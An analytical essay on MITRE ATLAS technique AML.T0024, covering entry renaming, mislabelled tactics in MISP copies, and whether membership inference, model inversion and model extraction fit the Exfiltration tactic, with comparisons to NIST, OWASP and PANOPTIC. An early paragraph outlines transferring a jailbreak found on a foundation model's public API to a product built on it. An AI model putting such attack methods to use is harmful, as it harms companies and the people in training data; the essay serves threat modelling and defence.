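Leftover wording suggests that MITRE replaced words without rewriting the entries. Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007) used to refer to "machine learning artifacts" and now refers to "AI learning artifacts", as if someone had replaced only "machine" with "AI". The definition of Persistence still mentions "ML artifacts". The current text of AML.T0024 also contains a grammatical error from the old text, that models "have been shown leak private information".

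The renaming didn't widen what AML.T0024 covers, because the main definition matches the one from early 2025 apart from the names. Under Extract AI Model, "machine learning as a service" became "artificial-intelligence-as-a-service".

AML.T0040 changed in substance as well as in name, as the MISP copy shows. According to a passage added with the new name, many products rely on the same few foundation models, which are too expensive for most companies to train. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on a company's product before accessing that product's API, by using the underlying model's public API to find a jailbreak that works and then trying it on the product.

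### What the new names do to software

AML.T0024 and its sub-techniques kept their identifiers after the renaming. Software that matches entries by identifier doesn't need to be updated for the change.

Software that matches by name will miss reports from 2024 if it searches for "AI Inference API", and recent ones if it searches for "ML Inference API". A tool that took its data from the early 2025 copy would mix the new name for AML.T0040 with old names for the sub-techniques of AML.T0024. Replacing "ML" with "AI" everywhere wouldn't fix all of this, because MITRE has also given some entries completely different names. In September 2025, for example, it renamed AML.T0053 from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

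ATLAS names can also clash with ATT&CK names. CIRCL's older copy had the number inside the name field, as in "Exfiltration via ML Inference API - AML.T0024", but MISP later removed the number. MISP also added a suffix to entries that share a name with one in ATT&CK, as in "Phishing (ATLAS)", but the early 2025 update removed it from more than a dozen of them. A program that combines the two catalogues by name could now confuse ATLAS's Phishing (AML.T0052) with ATT&CK's (T1566).

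MISP also gives each entry an internal identifier that differs from the one in MITRE's file, so the AML number is the safest way to match entries across copies.

A copy of the matrix can have the right technique numbers and still put techniques under the wrong tactics. In the MISP update, Domains (AML.T0008.002), which covers attackers acquiring web domains, appears as a sub-technique of Discover LLM Hallucinations, and so under Discovery. Malicious Package (AML.T0011.001) appears under Erode Dataset Integrity, an Impact technique. Going by their numbers, they belong under AML.T0008 and AML.T0011. The conversion script probably mixed up some internal links. AML.T0024 is in the right place, at least in the copies from CIRCL, but MITRE's own file is the safer source for which tactic a technique belongs to.

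### Platform labels

MISP's early 2025 copy lists the platform for every entry as "ATLAS". By release 2026.07, MITRE had divided the techniques among Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise. Almost all the technique records have a modification date of 27 May 2026 or later, which may be when MITRE added these platform labels.

AML.T0024 and its three sub-techniques have all three AI labels: Predictive, Generative and Agentic. AML.T0056 and AML.T0057 have only Generative and Agentic, and AML.T0086 has only Agentic. A company that runs a fraud detector and filters for predictive AI will therefore see AML.T0024 without most of the entries about chatbots. A company that filters for agentic AI will see AML.T0024 and the newer entries but not AML.T0025, which is labelled Enterprise, even though someone could break into the company's servers and copy its model.

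MITRE labels inversion (AML.T0024.001) as covering generative AI, but this is weak evidence that MITRE meant it to include a chatbot reciting its training text, because other labels in the file are wrong. Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) is labeled Predictive AI and Enterprise, although its definition begins with generative AI. The entry for stolen web session cookies (AML.T0091.001) discusses chat histories and agent control panels, but its only label is Predictive AI.

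## Whether privacy attacks belong under Exfiltration

Most entries MITRE has added to the Exfiltration column since 2023 concern things an attacker could copy, such as a system prompt, an email or a payroll file. Two of AML.T0024's sub-techniques are less like theft, because membership inference gives the attacker a probability and model inversion gives an estimate of data the attacker hasn't seen.

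There is little published criticism of the placement. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) come closest in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute. They map their own list of attacks onto ATLAS and name several that they think it lacks, but they don't dispute placing AML.T0024 under Exfiltration. The case against the placement therefore rests mostly on MITRE's own definitions.

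### Two readings of the definition

MITRE's definition of Exfiltration begins with stealing AI artifacts or information about an AI system, then keeps ATT&CK's language about taking data out of a network. AML.T0024's sub-techniques all fit the first part, but some fit the second part better than others.

| Sub-technique | As stealing artifacts or information | As moving data out of a network |
|---|---|---|
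| Membership inference | Fits, as information about the training set | Weak fit: only a score leaves, and the attacker already has the record |
| Model inversion | Fits, as part of a dataset, though often only an estimate | Partial fit: scores leave, and the attacker builds the record elsewhere |
| Model extraction | Fits, as a copy of a model | Better fit: answers leave in bulk, though the weights stay |

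The network language in the definition doesn't necessarily exclude privacy attacks. MITRE writes that techniques "typically" use a command and control channel or "an alternate channel". The word "typically" describes common practice rather than a requirement, and an API could count as an alternate channel. The definition also mentions limits on the size of transfers, and attackers who spread their queries over thousands of accounts are doing something similar.

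The sentence about motives is a bigger problem. It lists two reasons for stealing data, its value as intellectual property and its use in future operations, and neither applies to someone who wants to know whether a neighbour took part in an HIV study. AML.T0024 itself mentions privacy and personal data, so MITRE evidently meant to include such cases, but it hasn't added that motive to the tactic's description.

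Exfiltration fits privacy attacks better than the other columns of the matrix do. Discovery is for attackers who are orienting themselves before they decide what to do, whereas an attacker trying to learn someone's diagnosis has already decided. Collection is for gathering material that the attacker often steals in a later step, but an API's answer reaches the attacker at once. Impact covers disrupting systems and corrupting data, and its definition mentions a breach of confidentiality only as something the damage might conceal. Credential Access covers lost secrets, but only account names and passwords.

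### Inference as a form of taking

One objection to classifying privacy attacks as exfiltration is that they transfer no private data. The API returns the kind of answer its owner designed it to return, and the attacker infers the private information from those answers on their own computer.

Model inversion produces images similar to the training images but can't directly reconstruct the training data, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attacker may therefore get a face that was never in the company's files.

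The main argument for placing privacy attacks under Exfiltration is that tactics describe an attacker's goals, not mechanisms. A spy who memorises a document and writes it out at home has stolen its contents, even though the paper never left the building. MITRE isn't alone in treating a successful inference as a loss of secrecy. NIST's taxonomy also describes interactions with models that "exfiltrate sensitive information" from training data. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that both NIST and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, have highlighted membership inference as a potential confidentiality violation.

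The reply needs a limit, because attackers learn things their victims would rather hide at almost every stage of an attack. If all of that counted as exfiltration, most Discovery techniques would have to move to Exfiltration. A workable limit is to count only information the attacker wants for its own sake, which is roughly how MITRE separates its two entries for system prompts.

The objection is stronger for detection. A team used to ATT&CK's Exfiltration column will probably look for large or unusual transfers, and queries to an API may be neither. MITRE's D3FEND catalogue is of little help so far, because it connects attacks to defences through the digital objects they involve, such as files or network traffic, and its page *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* lists none yet.

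### What membership inference gives the attacker

Another objection applies only to membership inference. The attacker already has the record, so they can't steal it, and they only gain more confidence that it was in the training set.

How much more depends on the attack's error rates and on what the attacker believed beforehand. Suppose an attack flags 10% of the records that were in the training set (its true-positive rate) and 0.1% of those that weren't (its false-positive rate). If *p* is the attacker's prior, meaning the probability they gave to membership before the attack, then the probability after a flag is

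0.10*p* / (0.10*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

With a prior of 50%, this is 0.05 / 0.0505, or about 99%. The table shows the results for lower priors when the attacker tests 10,000 records.

| Share of tested records that are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged record is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 1% | 10 | About 10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | About 10 | 9% |

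In the first row, the attacker goes from 50% to near certainty that a flagged record was in the training data. If every training record came from an HIV patient, the attacker has in effect learned a diagnosis that the record alone may not have revealed, so the objection fails here.

The same applies to businesses. *Inference Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a company that tests its own customer records against a competitor's model to find out which customers they share. The company already had those records, but it still learned something the competitor would want to keep private.

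The attack misses 90% of members, though, and the attacker learns very little when it doesn't flag a record, since a prior of 50% falls only to about 47%. A low false-positive rate therefore matters a great deal, because an attack with good average accuracy might not identify anyone reliably. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate as critical for privacy audits that need high confidence.

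Recent evidence suggests that real attacks are often closer to the lower rows. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concluded that earlier work had overstated the effectiveness of LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, which uses shadow models. The attack's precision (the last column above) fell substantially from near-perfect levels when developers had taken standard steps against overfitting (a model fitting its training examples too closely) and members were a realistically small share of the records. The scores were still useful for ranking records by risk, which helps an auditor more than an attacker who wants to identify one person.

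Large language models are harder targets. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training their reference models on more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would get 0.5. The largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading commercial models, and an attack on one of those would require training many reference models at that larger scale.

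Part of the difficulty is the training data. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) points to its size and to the overlap between texts inside and outside the training set. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that near-duplicates blur what membership means. A text the developer never used may largely repeat one it did use, and a lightly edited copy may contain the same secret without matching the original. For these models, whether an exact text was in the training set may be the wrong question to ask about privacy.

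An attack that usually fails still belongs in the Exfiltration column if its aim is to steal information. The frequent failures do fit MITRE's decision to grade membership inference only as Feasible. Many people who run these attacks aren't trying to steal anything, though. According to Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, the attacks have become the de facto standard for measuring how much private information a model leaks.

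### Attacks that bypass the API

AML.T0024 is named for a channel, the inference API, but similar attacks can work without one. Vassilev and colleagues describe membership inference by attackers who know a model's architecture and parameters. They also describe research that reconstructed a classifier's training data from its parameters alone.

Suppose a company publishes its model's weights, and someone downloads them and recovers a customer's details on their own computer. No one has queried the company's API or entered its network. AML.T0025 would cover breaking in to steal the weights, but here the company had already published them when the details were recovered.

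Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) has separate sub-techniques for attackers with full access to the model and for those who can only query it, but AML.T0024 doesn't make this distinction. The definitions of its inversion and extraction sub-techniques mention the inference API, but the definition of membership inference doesn't. Membership inference using downloaded weights therefore fits the sub-technique but not its parent.

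Attacks on federated learning are another gap. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together by exchanging updates, often gradients, that each computes from its own data. Someone who sees a hospital's updates may be able to reconstruct some of its patient records before there is a finished model to query.

Like ATLAS, some other work leaves out privacy leaks during training. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, excludes leaks from gradients in distributed training. Vassilev and colleagues limit their discussion of privacy to models already in use, and note that most membership inference attacks assume the attacker can only send queries, so MITRE's entry covers the most studied case.

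This objection is about the technique's name. Someone who recovers customer details from downloaded weights has the same goal as someone who gets them through an API, so both belong under Exfiltration if either does. ATT&CK usually gives each route its own technique in the same column, and MITRE could do that here.

### Harm to people and harm to owners

AML.T0024 also groups together attacks that harm different parties. Membership inference and inversion can expose the people in the training data, while extraction mainly harms the model's owner. *SoK* acknowledges that extraction "strictly" targets a model's confidentiality rather than anyone's privacy. It includes extraction anyway, partly because other researchers study the attacks together and partly because an attacker can use an extracted model for membership inference or inversion.

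Kiribuchi and colleagues put model extraction and gathering information about training data in separate categories. They map the second category to AML.T0024 as a whole, even though the ATLAS entry also includes model extraction.

The strongest practical reason for separating them is that they need different defences. Differential privacy, a standard protection for training data, adds randomness to training to limit how much any single record can affect the result. The parameter ε sets that limit. In the simplest version of the guarantee, an attack's true-positive rate is at most *e*^ε times its false-positive rate.

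If ε is 1, the true-positive rate can be at most 2.7 times the false-positive rate, so a flag can raise a prior of 50% to at most 73%. The attack in the earlier example had a ratio of 100, which requires an ε of at least 4.6. Developers often accept much weaker limits to keep their models accurate. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census, which used an ε of 19.61. That would permit a ratio of more than 300 million, but these bounds describe the worst case, and actual leakage may be much lower.

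Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects only the training data. A company that adopts it to deal with AML.T0024 therefore does not address extraction, the only sub-technique that MITRE grades as Realized.

AML.T0024.000 has a similar problem because it also covers inferring global characteristics of the training data, which other researchers call property inference. Vassilev and colleagues report that several attempts to prevent property inference with differential privacy failed. The same defence can therefore work against one half of this sub-technique and not the other. Kiribuchi and colleagues list property inference as missing from ATLAS, along with attribute inference, which means working out one sensitive detail about a person. Neither has its own entry, but AML.T0024.000 covers property inference, and MITRE's entry on inversion covers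 attribute inference by mentioning the reconstruction of sensitive features.

Still, sorting the attacks by victim would produce overlapping groups. IBM's *Membership inference attack risk for AI* (2025) files membership inference under privacy but warns that it could show competitors how a company trained its model, which would make the model's owner the victim. An extracted model can also help an attacker learn about the people in the training data. The harm depends on what the attacker does with the result, which ATLAS covers in its Impact column.

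Grouping the attacks under one parent does little harm if analysts use the sub-technique codes. A privacy officer can't tell from an incident report that gives only AML.T0024 whether anyone's personal data is at risk.

### Where other schemes put the attacks

RAND's *Input Extraction* uses "model inversion" to mean recovering what users typed or uploaded, whereas ATLAS uses it to mean recovering training data. The table follows ATLAS's meaning.

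| Scheme | Sorts by | Membership inference | Model inversion | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Attacker's goal at each stage | Exfiltration | Exfiltration | Exfiltration, or AI Attack Staging if the copy is for a further attack |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Property the attacker violates | Privacy compromise | Privacy compromise, under reconstruction | Privacy compromise |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) | Weakness in the application | No entry of its own | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Unbounded Consumption |
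| PANOPTIC (2024) | Actions that harm individuals | Deriving information about individuals | Deriving information about individuals | None |

NIST's scheme is the closest to ATLAS because it also keeps the attacks together. It calls the class "privacy compromise". Vassilev and colleagues, who set out the scheme, explain that cybersecurity taxonomies usually use the term "confidentiality", while researchers on attacks against AI tend to use "privacy" for secrets about both data and models. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a guide for the security company NCC Group, also discusses inversion, membership inference and model cloning together, as "Extraction Attacks". There seems to be more agreement on the grouping than on its name.

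Under NIST's label, it doesn't matter whether anything moved, because a privacy compromise doesn't require a network or channel. But the label doesn't show where an attack fits in a sequence. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, and ATLAS can record that.

Sorting attacks by objective also produces duplicate entries. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that NIST lists model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, under three identifiers because it serves several objectives. They sort by technical method instead. ATLAS has the same problem with its two entries for copying a model.

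The OWASP list comes from a non-profit known for web security guidance, and its main readers are developers. The security company PurpleSec describes the Sensitive Information Disclosure category as covering personal data, confidential training data and proprietary algorithms, and calls inversion the category's "canonical extraction technique". OWASP puts copying a model through its API under Unbounded Consumption, alongside attacks that run up the owner's computing bill. This placement directs developers to usage limits, a sensible first defence against copying. The list covers only applications built on language models, so it is of little use to a bank worried about its fraud detector.

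PANOPTIC is MITRE's own model of privacy threats, and it differs the most from ATLAS. *The PANOPTIC™ Privacy Threat Model* (Katcher, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) limits it to threats against individual people, not systems or organisations, so it has no entry for model theft. It does cover harm without malicious intent, and the organisation holding the data can itself be the threat.

Suppose a clinic trains a model on patient records without the patients' consent, and an outsider uses membership inference to learn that one patient has HIV. In ATLAS, the attack is AML.T0024.000. In PANOPTIC, an analyst could record the outsider's inference as deriving sensitive information (PA09.01.03), the clinic's release of the model as "affording revelations" (PA10.01), and the missing consent as PA02.03. The ATLAS code would lead the clinic to examine its API and query logs, while the PANOPTIC codes would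 also lead it to ask whether it should have used the records.

Moving the attacks from ATLAS to a privacy scheme wouldn't be straightforward, because extraction would have no place in PANOPTIC. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports that LINDDUN, an older privacy framework with seven threat categories, doesn't cover membership inference or inversion, and presents a hybrid method to add them.

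Using several schemes together is more realistic. MITRE's *Privacy Threat Modeling for Everyone* (2024) recommends using PANOPTIC alongside cybersecurity threat models. For a project on genomic data, NIST's *Question 2* describes using LINDDUN to find possible threats in each data flow, then PANOPTIC to map attacks on the sequencing process. *PTMF* (Alalade and Matrawy, 2025) combines selected ATT&CK tactics with LINDDUN's threats in a single framework. A clinic could similarly keep the ATLAS code for its security team and add a PANOPTIC record for whoever is accountable to the patients.
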